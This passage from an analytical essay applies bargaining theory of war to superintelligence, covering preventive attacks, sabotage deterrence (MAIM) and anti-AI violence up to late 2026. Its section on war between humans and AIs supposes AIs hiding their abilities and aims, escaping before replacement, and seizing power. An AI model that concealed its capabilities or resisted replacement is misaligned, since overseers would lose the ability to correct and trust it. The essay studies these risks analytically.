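that is, if its fall in strength exceeds the combined costs of war. Powell finds a more general version of this rule behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and quarrels over things that make their owner stronger. AI chips are a prize of that last kind, because whoever gets them can use them to demand more.

The table shows how the example changes with its assumptions. All figures are percentages of the prize.

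| Change to the example | Fighting now | Most the rival can credibly offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | Attack |
| War costs each side 35% | 35 | 45 | A bargain is possible |
| Power has only an even chance of shifting | 50 | 60 | A bargain is possible |
| A third of the prize's value comes before the shift | 50 | 53 | A bargain is possible |
| The declining side would still win 35% of the time later | 50 | 55 | A bargain is possible |
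| The stakes triple but war is no more destructive | 63 | 17 | Attack |

The fourth row shows why speed matters. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can hand over everything it has in the meantime, so the other side does not have to trust a promise about the future. If the shift is sudden, the rising side has nothing to offer in advance.

The rule also assumes that nobody can enforce agreements, that both sides agree on the odds, that each acts as a single decision-maker and that a war now would settle the matter for good. If the loser could rebuild its data centres in two years, an attack would be worth much less. The rule is too optimistic in assuming that the rising side offers as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's own version, the rising side makes the demands and the declining side ends up with less.

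Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

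Superintelligence could shift power further and faster than Russian rearmament did, and the losing side might never be able to reverse the shift. It also raises the stakes (last row of the table), because destruction that would be intolerable in a border dispute may seem bearable if the alternative is permanent subjection. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might offset these dangers by helping countries make binding commitments, but states would need that help before the balance of power shifted.

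### Whether opponents of AI could fight a war

To fight a war, a side needs weapons, money and leaders its members will obey. Opponents of superintelligence are too divided to have any of these as a group. Anyone who took up arms would risk prison or death, and one more fighter would hardly affect the outcome.

Unlike rival states, camps within a country also share a government that can punish violence and enforce agreements. A company may not keep a promise to share the profits of AI, but it would find a tax on them harder to escape.

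This protection could fail in the situation that opponents fear. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives even an unarmed public a good deal of power. If AI could do all the work and the policing, the public would be the declining side, because it would later lose that power. Powell points out that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used similar reasoning to explain how some countries became democracies. In their account, an elite facing a revolution cannot credibly promise to share its wealth once the danger has passed, so it gives people the vote, which is harder to take back. A permanent public stake in AI companies might work the same way, if people demanded it while they still had leverage.

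In the October 2026 essay *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres raises the possibility of war over a handover of power to AI. The essay mainly criticizes "AI 2040", a scenario in which humanity willingly gives control to trustworthy superintelligent AIs. Torres complains that people who hope for this have not thought about how the transition would happen when almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AIs to take over. They may reply that the public will change its mind once it understands what AI can offer, but Torres thinks this is very unlikely. Torres presents the danger as a hypothesis about what might happen and supports no response beyond debate and persuasion.

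The scenario depends heavily on whether people would accept the transition to superintelligence willingly. Nobody has polled the world's 8.3 billion people on this, and many who dislike the plan may be unwilling to fight a war over it. A civil war would become much more plausible if an army or a set of regional governments split over AI, because the opposing sides would already have weapons and a chain of command.

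The two sides also have more room to bargain than their rhetoric suggests. Torres quotes Scott Alexander's warning that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", but Alexander also wants scientists to have the time they need to make AI safe. Many Americans who oppose superintelligence would allow it once it is safe, so both sides could accept a long delay. Opponents would still have to trust developers to wait, and the audits Larsen and Dean propose could help build that trust.

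### Deterrence by sabotage

States have no government above them to enforce a delay. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that threats of sabotage could enforce one instead. A state that raced towards superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could dominate them if it succeeded or lose control of the AI. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

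They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies read AI developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage training runs or steal model weights.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles hit the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They argue that MAIM is already the default because AI projects are so vulnerable to attack. No state can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

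In the bargaining model, a credible threat of sabotage keeps the balance of power from shifting, so nobody has a reason to start a preventive war. But sabotage is also a form of preventive attack, and the less the attacker stands to lose, the more tempting it becomes to carry out the threat that was meant to keep the peace. If the attacker loses 2% of the prize by disabling a project instead of 20%, a much smaller fear is enough to justify the attack, at least if the victim does not retaliate.

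Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs maintenance. They want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. An AI could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. States might even install joint off-switches. They intend the standoff to give states a reason to accept verification, not to last for decades.

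Hidden sabotage fits poorly with MAIM because it has to go unnoticed, while deterrence works only if each side knows what the other can and will do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which gives attackers cover. These failures would also leave a state unable to tell whether its rival had attacked or its own engineers had made a mistake. A government might then retaliate for an accident, or never realise that anyone had tried to deter it.

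Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the arrangement would become unstable if states protected their projects so well that only missiles could stop them. A government would have to choose between risking a much wider war and letting its rival go ahead, and the rival might bet that the government would back down. Progress in AI also comes in small steps, so there may be no obvious moment to carry out the threat.

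Other critics question the motives MAIM assumes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument's premises one by one, starting with whether China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. It also notes that treating a country as a single decision-maker suits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key choices. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate but favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

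### How likely a preventive attack is

The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and finds a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) instead judge war unlikely in absolute terms, after considering several pressures for attack in three scenarios. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

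A state that already has AGI knows what it is about to lose, which helps explain the second finding. The state without AGI has more to fear, but it is also weaker, and before AGI exists it can only guess how much difference AGI will make. The nuclear age offers a partial parallel. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither the Soviet Union nor China.

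Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect restraint again. If the combined losses from a war would equal the full value of the prize, no state could lose more by growing weaker than both sides would lose by fighting. But leaders might wrongly expect a cyberattack on a data centre to lead to far smaller losses.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the study, says that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. In the worked example, the declining side should attack only if it is more than two-thirds sure that power will shift. Inspections that reduced its suspicion from 80% to 50% would remove the reason to fight, even without proving that the rival had no secret project.

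Whether a dispute over superintelligence ends in force depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on AI itself. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study found that attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting lead for whoever builds superintelligence first. People who share those expectations could make a government more willing to attack by convincing it that superintelligence is near, but keeping leaders ignorant would be worse, because they could not prepare or negotiate.

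Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose reducing the fear of coming second. They want the United States to become resilient enough to survive the transition however it goes, and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the example, a state that could still win 35% of the time after its rival got superintelligence would have no reason to attack. The approach works only if resilience is possible, which is doubtful against an AI that could invent new weapons faster than people could respond.

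The rising side can also give up some of its advantage. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains to reduce the incentive for a preventive war. A state leading in AI could share chips or access to its models for the same reason. Most governments would find this hard to justify to voters, but it might be less harmful than a war.

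### War between humans and AIs

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to a different pair of enemies in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AIs of roughly human ability that together are about as powerful as humanity and want different things. Different aims do not by themselves lead to war. As a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out, economists often assume that strangers care nothing for one another's interests, and their models rarely predict that they will fight. Goldstein thinks war is nevertheless a serious risk, for three reasons:

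- People find it hard to measure what AIs can do, and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, so the two sides could disagree about who would win.
- AIs may grow stronger quickly, especially if they improve themselves, so any bargain could soon be out of date.
- Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or prisoners. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which leaves no obvious limit for both sides to respect.

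Humans are the declining side here. They can switch AIs off today and lose little, but may be unable to later, so by the rule they should act early. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its abilities and aims, as Japan hid its strength in 1904. That would make the information problem worse and could lead people to shut down AIs that meant no harm.

Goldstein suggests better monitoring of AI capabilities, caps on how fast they improve, and AIs that reason more like humans. He also suggests giving AIs territory, citizenship or a democratic state of their own. Monitoring and caps follow directly from the theory, since monitoring reduces uncertainty and caps slow the shift in power. Citizenship is riskier because an AI that can copy itself a billion times could outvote the human voters of any country, and territory would give AIs a base from which to grow stronger.

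One reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that neither humanity nor AI would be a single party. Goldstein answers that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader compared dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison is less persuasive for AIs that can understand an offer and plan around it, though they might still break a deal. A third reader doubted that AI would stay near the human level for long. If it passes through that stage in months, there will be little time to build institutions for peace.

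In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals face a prisoner's dilemma by default, in which each does best to disable the other first. Protecting AIs from cruelty would not change this, so they propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and both would lose the future gains from trade if they fought.

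In the bargaining model, trade gives each side more to lose from war. If trade were worth an extra 15% of the prize to each side, the loss from war would rise from 20% to 35%, enough in the table to make a bargain possible. Rights could also make human promises more believable. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little to lose by trying to escape now, but it might wait if a court would enforce its claim to payment.

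The proposal works less well as AIs become more powerful relative to humans. Trade protects people only while AIs gain more from trading with them than from taking their property. Horses also did valuable work, but their numbers collapsed when engines did it better. By the rule, if AIs were certain to win a war and would lose only 1% of the prize by fighting, humans could count on at most 1% of it. That might be plenty in a vastly richer economy, but only if AIs kept respecting property after they no longer had to. Property rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth, which could speed up the shift in power that makes bargains fail.

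An AI's speed is also a problem for any peace that depends on institutions. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would experience 5,000 years in 50 calendar years. If legal systems broke down once every 250 years of the AI's time, people would need to keep their property and their lives through 20 collapses in those 50 years.

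## Violence and political conflict up to December 2026

De Garis predicted that extremists would assassinate the heads of AI companies well before any war began. According to American prosecutors, a man tried to kill the head of one such company in April 2026.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, starting a small fire on a gate but injuring nobody. Soon afterwards a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters.

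The prosecutors' account of Moreno-Gama's motive relies heavily on a document that police say he was carrying. An FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) describes it as a written attack on AI and AI company executives. Its author wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of other executives and investors. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and asked others to join his movement. The local US attorney said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

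Of the two federal charges, attempting to destroy property carries up to 20 years in prison and possessing an unregistered weapon carries up to 10. California has brought eight more charges, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. They include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. AP's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) puts the possible sentence at 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on May 5, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

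His public defender, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis and denies that he wanted to hurt anyone. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also said he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with the dangers of AI, and suggested that prosecutors were trying to win Altman's favour, Newsday reports. At a hearing on July 8, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that point. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. No court had tried the charges by then, and the law presumes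 him innocent.

Early reports made the violence look more organised than the evidence supports. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and that they thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted gunfire near Altman's home two days after the firebombing as a second attack, but OpenAI told Fox News that the gunfire had no connection with Altman.

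### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Within days, people were arguing over whether those who warn of extinction shared the blame. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite". Others answered that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves. San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on its "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

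Much of the criticism fell on PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (PauseAI, 2026) condemned the attack and said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server in about two years. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could be a call for a protest as easily as for an attack.

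PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but if the prosecutors are right, contact with such a campaign did not stop this suspect. One case cannot show how many other people such contact has stopped.

Some critics argue that anyone who really believed AI companies were about to kill everyone would think violence justified, so people who profess this belief must be either insincere or secretly in favour of violence. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by Mowshowitz, collects such taunts, such as asking a campaigner why she doesn't bomb a data centre. Their argument depends on violence being effective. Killing an executive would leave the company's researchers, chips and rivals in place, and would discredit everyone asking for a law. As Soares put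 it, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mowshowitz adds that such violence would be immoral even if it were effective.

Mowshowitz thinks people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect. But he wants them to stop calling developers "murderers" or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He also objects when accelerationists call people murderers for delaying a cure. By that standard, Andreessen's description of deaths from slower AI as "a form of murder" is also unacceptable.

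The Altman case is weak evidence about the effects of such warnings. If the document is genuine, fear of extinction helped determine the target. But *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that the suspect had also talked of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurer in a killing unrelated to AI. Mental illness may have mattered more than either influence. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, does not blame the safety community but thinks it must actively work to prevent radicalisation. This seems the right response, since the warning may be true but a few people could use it to justify killing.

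### Attacks with other motives

Other protests against AI companies were mostly disruptive rather than violent. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors during a demonstration (IBTimes UK, *'Regain Your Humanity'*, 2026). In August 2026 police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). A month later protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers". *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) links that attack to fear of an AI doomsday, but people also hate data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction.

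Local disputes over data centres have led to violence and death threats. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data centre in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". In May the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned, citing death threats over a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the Miami Herald reports. The people behind a foiled plot to kill senior officials at a White House sporting event in June had several grievances, including data centres' water use, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026).

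European anarchists have done more physical damage. In November 2025 a cell set fire to the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, near Paris, and accused its owner of complicity in surveillance and war. In January 2026 a German network called Vulkangruppe cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin, saying it was acting against fossil fuels and AI's electricity demands. These groups would object to a data centre even if it could never produce superintelligence. Vulkangruppe's attacks began long before most people had heard of the existential risks of superintelligence. Lubrano counts at least 13 since 2011.

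Some threats are personal, and others may not be serious. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children over a supposed theft. Another man slipped into the company's lobby, said he had come to warn that an executive was "going to be killed", and left without violence or an arrest. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (AFP, 2026) reports that the man had told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after the chatbot frustrated him.

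Of these incidents, only the attack on Altman's home is a clear example of alleged violence to prevent human extinction. Counting the others too would greatly exaggerate how many Terrans have used violence.

### How common the violence is

Nobody knows how many attacks on technology there have been. Mauro Lubrano, who studies such attacks at the University of Bath, says that no comprehensive database exists and that officials often classify them as anarchist, environmentalist or far-right. Even the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology between 1978 and 1996, is often recorded as an environmentalist.

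The partial figures suggest a small but growing problem:

- The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group, recorded 550 threats and acts of harassment against local officials in the United States in 2025. It found at least six cases related to AI or data centres in the year to April 2026. The periods differ slightly, but this is only about 1% of the total.
- The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, found hundreds of posts with threatening language about data centres in a year of monitoring social media. They were a small fraction of all the opposition, and most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, not people. The volume of opposition has been higher since April 2026.
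- An eco-extremist network that began in Mexico in 2011 has claimed 48 attacks on technology and the people behind it, including the murder of a nanotechnology researcher. Its activity has declined in recent years.

Left-wing and anarchist groups were responsible for 36% of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, according to Europol figures that Lubrano cites. The figure includes attacks on many targets besides technology, and most of these groups' attacks damage property without hurting anyone. American political violence was also rising for reasons unrelated to AI, according to Princeton SPIA (2026), so some of the people who threatened AI companies would probably have threatened someone else instead.

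*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the attack on Altman's home as one more step in a gradual escalation that most people had not noticed. Lubrano expects more sabotage and worries about copycats. Public reactions give some reason for that worry. After the Indianapolis shooting, one of the most popular replies to a Heatmap writer's post came from someone who said they would vote to acquit the gunman. Very few of the people who applaud violence online will ever hurt anyone, but their applause could encourage the few who might.

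Lubrano also warns against treating ordinary critics of AI as a security threat, because this could convince them that peaceful opposition is useless. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, a September report by Krištopaitytė (2026), is troubling for this reason. A company whose staff have received death threats has good reason to watch for more, but that is very different from tracking everyone who protests.

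### The peaceful conflict

Peaceful opponents have achieved far more than violent ones. Local campaigns held up $130 billion worth of American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. New York then became the first state to impose a moratorium on the largest data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently. Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre built nearby. Most of these campaigns are about electricity bills and water rather than superintelligence, but they could still slow the growth of computing power.

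The rival campaign spending by Andreessen's allies and Anthropic is peaceful too, and both sides are competing for votes within the existing parties.

In Congress, members have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

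- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

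The last proposal comes closest to what the Terrans want, and it would work through inspectors and courts. But 18 months is a long wait if OpenAI gets its automated AI researcher by March 2028.

President Trump's position has shifted several times. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His language about the danger has changed more than his policy, but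 the shifts suggest that he is not firmly committed to either camp.

In a speech on November 30, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The compact would be much milder than the worldwide ban in de Garis's story, and it depends on governments agreeing to it.

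The companies also face internal conflict. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report relies on what employees told journalists, so it is unclear how widespread these views are.

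### Events compared with de Garis's sequence

The table compares the seven stages of de Garis's 2008 forecast with events up to December 2026.

| De Garis's stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Machines visibly get smarter each year | Yes, sooner than he expected, and mainly through chatbots and software agents instead of robots |
| Alarm spreads from researchers to the public | Yes, but more than a decade later than he expected, and much of it concerns jobs, water and electricity |
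| Political parties form for and against artilects | No, since each American party contains people on both sides |
| Extremists assassinate company heads and sabotage factories | One alleged attempt to kill a company head, and sabotage mostly by anarchists with other aims |
| Terrans take over a world government and start killing | Nothing comparable |
| Cosmists strike back | No attacks, though critics of AI have received online threats |
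| Billions die | No |

Events have also departed from the order de Garis predicted, since the alleged assassination attempt came before any party had formed around the issue. His sequence also leaves out dissent inside AI companies, because it puts the builders on one side and the frightened public on the other. This omission is odd, since de Garis himself feared what he was building.

The matches do little to support his forecast of war, because they would probably have happened anyway. Powerful new technologies often alarm the public, and violence can break out without growing into a war, as it did over abortion. In the 1810s, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines, fought soldiers and killed a mill owner, but that violence did not lead to a civil war either.

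The matches are only weak evidence that the forecast is right. Suppose that before these events, someone gave the forecast a 1% chance of being right, and that public alarm and scattered violence were certain if it was right and 80% likely if it was wrong. Seeing them should then raise the 1% to only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8), or about 1.25%. If they were only 50% likely under a wrong forecast, the new figure would still be only about 2%.

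The later stages would be much better evidence, because they are unlikely unless something like his forecast is true. Their absence is not strong evidence against him, since he expected the war to come decades from now. But he cannot treat the early matches as confirmation and also maintain that how the war comes about hardly matters.

The conflict would look more like a war if there were an armed organisation with money and recruits, if a major party excused attacks on AI companies, or if soldiers and police refused to protect one side. A lone suspect with a history of mental illness is not evidence of any of these. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned, called the attack on Altman's home "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).
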